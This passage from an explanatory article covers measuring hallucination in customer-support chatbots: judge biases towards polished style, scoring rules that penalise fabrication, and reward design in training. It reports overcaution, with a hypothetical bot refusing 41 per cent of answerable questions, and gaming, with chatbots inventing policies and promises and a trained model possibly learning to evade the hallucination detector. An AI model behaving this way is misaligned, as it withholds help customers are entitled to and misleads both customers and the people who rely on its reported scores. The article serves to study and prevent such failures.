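This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new replies as on the labelled sample. T-Tech's figures show that this assumption can fail badly. Even after the label corrections, its judge flagged 19 per cent (67 of 348) of the answers that were acceptable by the reviewers' criteria. But it flagged only 8.6 per cent of all the final chatbot's answers, so the formula would give a negative rate. The final version probably makes fewer harmless additions than the chatbots that produced the labelled answers. A company needs to label a fresh sample whenever it changes the chatbot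 substantially. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also advises against sharing one calibration between models without a specific justification.

### Fluent and polite replies

A judge can agree with people on average and still be too lenient towards replies that sound good. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judge models for several biases and found that style had the largest effect. Style bias scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of text with headings and lists over plain prose, while scores for answer order were no higher than 0.04.

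*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges prefer confident, authoritative wording even when the content is wrong, and *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites a finding that they prefer eloquent answers to more accurate ones. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) discusses a possible explanation, which is that judges favour text they find easy to predict. Such text would include a chatbot's invented promise of a replacement.

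Much of this research asks judges to choose the better of two answers, and politeness in customer support is a narrower question. A judge that checks each claim against a prompt has less opportunity to reward style. The kettle shop can test its own judge by writing pairs of replies that make the same claims in different tones:

- "We'll send you a replacement."
- "I'm so sorry about your kettle! We'll send you a replacement."

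The judge should fail both the plain and the warm version of a reply that contains an invented promise. If it fails the plain version and passes the warm one, the shop has found a bias that an average kappa could hide. The test also needs pairs that should pass, because a judge that failed everything would otherwise appear unbiased.

LinkedIn's results suggest that separate scores help. Wang and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 100 support chats, then removed parts of the evaluation to see how agreement changed. Three trained reviewers supplied the labels without knowing which system had produced each reply, and they agreed with each other 92 per cent of the time.

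| Evaluation | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| All separate scores | 87% |
| Without completeness | 86% |
| Without relevance | 82% |
| Without groundedness | 76% |
| One overall score only | 67% |

Groundedness, which measures whether the retrieved articles support the reply, made the largest difference of the three separate scores. Asking only for an overall score was worse than leaving out any one of them. With 100 chats, the one-point difference for completeness is too small to be meaningful, but the 20-point drop is too large to dismiss. The experiment didn't test tone directly, so it can't show whether the overall score was worse because polite replies raised the judge's scores.

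A checker that doesn't use a language model can avoid scoring answers on their tone, but an early attempt missed a lot. In *Is Our Chatbot Telling Lies?* (2024), Lassche, Overeem and Rastogi describe the checker they built for AFAS, a Dutch software company whose support staff checked the chatbot's answers before customers saw them. They avoided judge models because these were slow, expensive and inconsistent at the time. Their program gave an answer the lowest score if it named a button or menu item that wasn't in the supplied documents, and the highest score if it copied instructions almost word for word. Otherwise, it combined several measures of wording.

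The program gave the lowest score to 55 per cent of the answers that staff had rated completely untrue, but also to 12 per cent of those they had rated completely true. The 55 per cent is probably 6 answers out of 11, since the other percentages for that group also fit a total of 11. Across the test answers, the program's scores correlated with the staff ratings at 0.28 in Dutch and at 0.37 when the researchers translated some of the text into English.

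Only one employee rated each answer, so the researchers couldn't measure agreement among staff. Staff also gave some true answers three stars or fewer because they knew a better solution that wasn't in the documents. As at T-Tech, the raters' own knowledge accounted for part of the gap between them and the checker.

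## Combining the scores without rewarding silence

A chatbot that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero, but it is useless. Milder cases are harder to notice, because a chatbot that declines a few more questions each month appears to be getting more reliable.

### Two chatbots and 100 questions

Suppose the kettle shop tests two chatbots on 100 questions. The supplied context contains the answers to 70 of them but not the other 30. A grader labels each reply as a fabrication, a refusal or a grounded answer, which is one where the context supports every claim.

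| Questions | Reply | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 answerable | Grounded answer | 64 | 40 |
| | Fabrication | 2 | 1 |
| | Refusal | 4 | 29 |
| 30 unanswerable | Fabrication | 9 | 1 |
| | Refusal | 21 | 29 |

Bot A fabricates in 11 per cent of its replies and Bot B in 2 per cent. But 58 of Bot B's 100 replies are refusals. If the grader counts only substantive answers, Bot A fabricates in 11 of 75, or 14.7 per cent, and Bot B in 2 of 42, or 4.8 per cent.

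The second rate is harder to lower by declining more questions. If Bot A declined a random half of the questions it now answers, its fabrications per reply would fall to about 5.5 per cent, but its fabrications per substantive answer would stay at 14.7 per cent. A chatbot could still lower the second rate by answering only the easiest questions.

Bot B declined 29 of the 70 questions it could have answered, which neither rate shows. Its over-refusal rate is 41 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for Bot A. When the two chatbots answered these questions, they were about equally reliable, with fabrications in 2 of Bot A's 66 answers and 1 of Bot B's 41. Bot B's advantage comes almost entirely from the unanswerable questions, where Bot A invented nine answers.

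If a customer asks how long they have to return a kettle and the prompt gives 30 days, the reply "I do not have that information" is false. A strict grader could mark it as a contradicted claim, but it is better to count it only as an over-refusal, so that each reply appears once in the table. "We don't accept returns" is still a fabrication, because it misstates the shop's policy.

### Putting a price on fabrication

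To rank the chatbots with a single score, the shop has to decide how many good answers one fabrication cancels out. Let a grounded answer earn 1 point, a refusal 0 and a fabrication −*k*. The scores are then:

- Bot A: 64 − 11*k*
- Bot B: 40 − 2*k*

| Penalty *k* | Bot A | Bot B | Declining everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 53 | 38 | 0 |
| 3 | 31 | 34 | 0 |
| 9 | −35 | 22 | 0 |

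Bot A gives 24 more grounded answers and 9 more fabrications than Bot B, so their scores are equal when 24 = 9*k*, or *k* ≈ 2.67. Above that penalty, Bot B scores higher. If the owner thinks that one invented refund does more harm than three good answers do good, Bot B is the better choice. At a penalty of 9, a chatbot that declines everything would serve the shop better than Bot A.

The flipping point also depends on the mix of questions. If only 10 per cent of customers' real questions are unanswerable and both chatbots behave as they did in the test, Bot A's inventions matter less, Bot B's over-refusals matter more, and the ranking flips at about 7.8. A test set with many unanswerable questions is useful for finding inventions, but the shop should reweight the results to match its real conversations before choosing a chatbot.

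### When answering pays

The penalty for a wrong answer also determines how sure a chatbot should be before it answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose stating this threshold in the test question. Their instruction is to answer only if confidence is above *t*, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.

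Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being correct. Its expected score is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering pays when this is above 0. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the second of these as 2.)

Conversely, a penalty of *k* gives a threshold of *k*/(1 + *k*). The two chatbots' ranking flips at a penalty of 2.67, which gives a threshold of about 0.73. This is also the share of Bot A's 33 extra answers that are grounded, so those extra answers are worth having only if the shop would accept answers with a 73 per cent chance of being grounded.

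Without a penalty for wrong answers, guessing can never lower a score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* surveys grade answers only as right or wrong. A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, yet it had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

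Other papers use the same rule with different numbers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − *t* points for a correct answer, −*t* for a mistake and 0 for declining, so the expected score of answering is *p* − *t*. Kalai and colleagues prefer to give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a mistake and *t* for declining, because people find a reward for abstaining easier to understand. All three versions rank chatbots in the same order. For a company's own reports, a version with a penalty is clearer, because a chatbot that declines everything gets 0. If declining earned 0.75, the same chatbot would get 75 points out of 100.

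These rules were written for tests of knowledge, where *p* is the chance that an answer is true. Under the strict rule, *p* must be the chance that the supplied context supports the answer. For a phone number that a chatbot learned in training but that isn't in its context, *p* is close to 0, whatever probability the chatbot assigns to the number being correct. The threshold matters more when the context is open to interpretation, for example about when the 30-day return period begins.

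A long reply can fall below the threshold even when each of its claims is likely to be supported. If a reply contains six claims, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being supported, the chance that all six are supported is about 74 per cent. At a threshold of 75 per cent, the chatbot shouldn't send that reply, but it can drop one claim instead of declining the question, which raises the chance to about 77 per cent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* similarly describes the ideal as the most useful response in which the model is at least *t* confident.

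### Stated thresholds and actual behaviour

A model may not follow the threshold it is given. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on general-knowledge questions without documents. At a threshold of 0.75, the models declined an average of 20 per cent of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 per cent. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share declined by 0.8 percentage points, when the share should have risen.

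Without the line, all 12 models scored worse at the 0.75 threshold than they would have by declining everything. They barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt included the probability that their answer was correct. Wording had a much larger effect. The models refused 55 per cent of the time when instructed to say "I don't know" if unsure, with no threshold, but only 9 per cent of the time when given the 0.75 threshold and asked for a short reply.

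Larger models do somewhat better. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but gave its confidence only about two-thirds of the weight it should have. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Moon notes that these also declined more often at higher thresholds, but still scored worse at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 than if they had declined every question.

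This is a problem for a company that wants to control its chatbot by writing a penalty into the prompt. The kettle shop can still use the penalty to compare chatbots that were not given it. But this also means that an instruction such as "decline if you are unsure" can cut the hallucination rate without making the chatbot any better at identifying which questions it can answer. The shop could tell whether the chatbot had improved in this way only by checking which questions it declines.

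A company can also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model, in a separate chat, whether its own answer was correct, then used answers with known grades to convert the response into a probability that the answer was correct. A program kept the answer only if this probability exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the program kept answers to 46 per cent of questions, compared with 7 per cent under the "I abstain" line, and scored higher. But when the graded answers came from one collection of questions and Moon used the program on another, it scored lower at 0.75 than it would have by declining every question. For a support chatbot, the graded answers should therefore come from its own customers' questions.

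### Fabrications that cost different amounts

A single penalty counts an invented remark about recycled cardboard as heavily as an invented promise of a replacement. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the harm from an error depends on context, contrasting a made-up acronym with a made-up capacity limit for a lift. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but that this is impractical for general tests because the harm varies with the application and its users.

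A company grading its own chatbot has only one application and knows its users, so it can weight errors differently. The kettle shop could deduct 1 point for a harmless addition and 10 for an invented phone number, policy or remedy. But each extra weight is another number somebody can adjust until their preferred chatbot wins. The shop should fix the weights before the test and publish the counts, so that anyone who disagrees can recalculate the score.

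### Credit for good refusals

The scoring rule gives every refusal 0, whether it is a stiff admission of not knowing or includes the shop's email address. One remedy is to add credit based on the five-grade scale. For example, a correct refusal could earn nothing at grade 2, a quarter point at grade 3 and half a point at grade 4. The grades might be as follows.

| Refusals of unanswerable questions | Bot A | Bot B |
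|---|---|---|
| Grade 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Grade 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Grade 4 | 2 | 20 |
| Extra points | 2 | 11.5 |

The scores become 66 − 11*k* and 51.5 − 2*k*, and the ranking reverses at a penalty of about 1.6 instead of 2.67. The credit must apply only to unanswerable questions. If it also applied to the other 70, Bot B could earn up to 14.5 more points for declining questions it should have answered.

Credit for refusals also raises the confidence a chatbot needs before it answers. If declining earns *r* points, answering has the higher expected score only when *p* > (*k* + *r*)/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 3 and a credit of half a point, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.875. The credit therefore strengthens a chatbot's incentive to decline when it can't determine whether a question is answerable.

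A bigger drawback is that good refusals can now offset fabrications. With a penalty of 3, six refusals at grade 4 cancel out one invented promise of a replacement. The combined score can help with a close choice between two chatbots, but the shop should not use it to decide whether either is fit to launch.

### Training on precision or coverage alone

A scoring rule has stronger effects when a company trains a model on it, because the model learns whatever behaviour scores highest. Stoianov and colleagues trained versions of T-Tech's chatbot with different rewards. Each version wrote several replies to a past customer, judge models scored them, and training made the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

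The rewards used precision and coverage. Precision measures how well the retrieved evidence supports the claims in the chatbot's reply. Coverage measures how much of a human operator's reply the chatbot reproduces, counting only the operator's claims that the chatbot's sources could support. The researchers then tested each version on 500 past conversations. The hallucination rate covers only text answers and also counts violations of the response rules. Intent match is the share of all outcomes, including handoffs and questions to the customer, that address what the customer needs.

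| Reward | Hallucination rate | Intent match | Text answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision alone | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Coverage alone | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| Both, as an F1 score | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| Final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

Rewarding coverage alone produced a chatbot that addressed most customers' needs but hallucinated in three-quarters of its answers, since unsupported additions didn't lower its score. Rewarding precision alone made the chatbot evasive, since it could avoid unsupported claims by keeping replies short, skipping parts of the question or passing the customer to an operator. Its hallucination rate was still well above the final version's, probably in part because breaking response rules doesn't lower precision.

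An F1 score penalises invention and omission equally. It is 2*pc*/(*p* + *c*), where *p* now stands for precision and *c* for coverage. The final reward starts instead from *p*(0.3 + 0.7*c*), which penalises invention more heavily.

| Reply | F1 | Final formula |
|---|---|---|
| Everything supported, half the points covered | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Half supported, every point covered | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Everything supported, no points covered | 0 | 0.30 |

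Changing the formula lowered the hallucination rate from 17.2 to 12.3 per cent while the rest of the reward stayed the same. A more detailed set of penalties then lowered it to 8.1 per cent and raised intent match from 60.5 to 70.5 per cent. Support-quality assessors had reviewed 674 replies, and their comments became checks for faults such as failing to explain when a bonus would arrive. The reward also included a penalty for missing the customer's intent. This is good evidence that a chatbot can fabricate less without becoming less helpful, provided that the reward also penalises unhelpful replies.

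The final reward gives partial credit for declining. If a program recognises an honest refusal of an unanswerable request, the reply gets at least 0.5 for coverage. A refusal with fully supported claims can therefore earn 0.65 from the formula, compared with 1 for a complete answer. Replies that make no factual claims get at most 0.6 for precision, which would limit a bare "I don't know" to 0.39. As on the five-grade scale, a refusal earns more if it also tells the customer something useful and true.

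The choice of denominator matters here too. The version trained to imitate example answers hallucinated in 13.6 per cent of its text answers, but it gave a text answer in only 60.2 per cent of conversations. Counted over all conversations, it gave a flagged answer in about 8.2 per cent, and the final version did so in about 7.6 per cent. The final version's advantage nearly disappears on this count because it answered many more questions. It gave unflagged text answers in about 81 per cent of conversations, compared with 52 per cent for the imitation version. However, the imitation version had the higher intent match, at 80.4 per cent, so some of its other responses must have suited the customer.

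### Live trials at T-Tech

Stoianov and colleagues then tested four models on real customers for nine days, alongside the company's old bot, which followed fixed dialogue paths. Each served about 3,800 customers. The main measure was the share of conversations closed without a human operator.

| Version | Hallucination rate in the earlier test | Closed without an operator | Change in operator time per customer |
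|---|---|---|---|
| Old bot | Not reported | 63.3% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.8–17.5% | 85.2% | −29.2% |
| Imitation | 13.6% | 82.2% | −26.9% |
| Style | 23.5% | 78.6% | −11.0% |
| Final | 8.6% | 84.4% | −28.6% |

The style version was trained with a reward for matching the structure, level of detail and tone of a good operator's reply. In paired comparisons on past conversations, a judge model preferred it to the final version in 74.2 per cent of votes, excluding ties. The judge had agreed reasonably well with people on such pairs (kappa 0.63). With live customers, though, the style version closed fewer conversations than any other trained model and saved much less operator time. Its replies looked more like a good operator's, but the comparison did not check whether their facts were correct.

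The hallucination rate didn't predict closures reliably either. GPT-5.5 closed the most conversations even though its rate was about twice the final version's. The share of closed conversations measures containment, so it includes customers who leave believing an invented answer. T-Tech chose the final version partly because assessors found critical errors in 0.9 per cent of its reviewed conversations, compared with 3.1 per cent for the imitation version.

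A larger trial compared the final version of the new chatbot with the old bot over eight days, with more than 17,500 conversations each. The share of conversations closed without an operator rose from 63.3 to 80.8 per cent. Repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1 to 28.9 per cent, which suggests that most of the extra closures weren't customers giving up. Assessors found at least one error in 9.3 per cent of the new chatbot's reviewed interactions and in 25.9 per cent of the old bot's. Average satisfaction was slightly lower, at 4.38 compared with 4.45, but the difference was not statistically significant.

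The trial changed the documents, tools and model at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the reward. A chatbot that issues refunds could do more damage than one that only looks things up, even with the same error rate.

### Better conversation and more hallucination at ByteDance

ByteDance's results show how an overall score can hide a rise in fabrication. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* describes OlaMind, a method for training support models in stages. The first stage taught models the reasoning and service strategies of expert staff. The next rewarded good dialogue, policy compliance and correct tool use, but did not penalize hallucination. The last added penalties for hallucination and business risks. The table shows one commercial model's results across these stages, with dialogue quality scored from 1 to 5 by a judge model.

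| Stage | Dialogue quality | Hallucination rate | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.28 | 23.7% | 67.0 |
| Learning from experts | 3.81 | 43.9% | 71.1 |
| Rewards for service | 4.25 | 38.1% | 79.7 |
| Penalties added | 4.03 | 19.7% | 83.6 |

After the first stage, the model sounded more like an expert and hallucinated almost twice as often. The overall score still rose by four points, because it averages five measures and the other four improved. For example, the rate of business risks such as overcommitting fell from 31.1 to 11.1 per cent. A company that looked only at the overall score would have considered this model an improvement.

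Hallucination rates in two smaller models followed the same pattern, rising after the first stage and falling below their starting points after the last. In one example, a user asked about a missing "Gold Coins" section. After the second stage, the model invented a system policy to explain why the section was missing and promised that some workarounds would succeed. After the last stage, the model made no such promise.

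The hallucination penalty accounts for much of the final improvement. When the researchers left it out of the last stage, the hallucination rate was 32.7 per cent instead of 19.7, while dialogue quality was almost the same, at 4.07 instead of 4.03. The penalty used the benchmark's own method of detecting hallucinations, so the model may partly have learned to avoid detection. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because people found a hallucination rate of under 10 per cent in live conversations.

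### A reporting template

A company can avoid these problems by reporting fabrication, over-refusal and refusal quality separately. Here is a template filled in for the kettle shop's two chatbots.

| Measure | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|
| **Fabrication** | | |
| Per reply | 11 of 100 (11%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |
| Per substantive answer | 11 of 75 (14.7%) | 2 of 42 (4.8%) |
| On unanswerable questions | 9 of 30 (30%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
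| **Over-refusal** | | |
| On answerable questions | 4 of 70 (6%) | 29 of 70 (41%) |
| **Refusal quality on unanswerable questions** | | |
| Grade 2, stiff admission | 15 of 21 | 3 of 29 |
| Grade 3 or 4, helpful refusal | 6 of 21 | 26 of 29 |

The report should also state what counted as supplied context, which system prompt the chatbot used, and which judge graded the replies. If the company adds a combined score, it should state the penalty used and the point at which the ranking reverses. Questions that the supplied context only partly covers should be grouped with the unanswerable ones.

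Neither chatbot is ready for customers, and the template shows they need different fixes. Bot A invents answers to almost a third of the unanswerable questions, so its instructions need a firmer rule against guessing. When it does admit that it doesn't know, its replies are stiff and should include the email address. Bot B declines unanswerable questions well but also refuses far too many answerable ones. The owner should read those 29 over-refusals to see whether the bot missed the relevant line in the prompt or took an instruction to be careful too literally.

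After each repair, the shop should run all 100 questions again, because an instruction that stops Bot A from inventing content could also increase its over-refusals. It should add more questions before relying on small differences, because two fabrications in 100 replies are consistent with a true rate between about 0.2 and 7 per cent.
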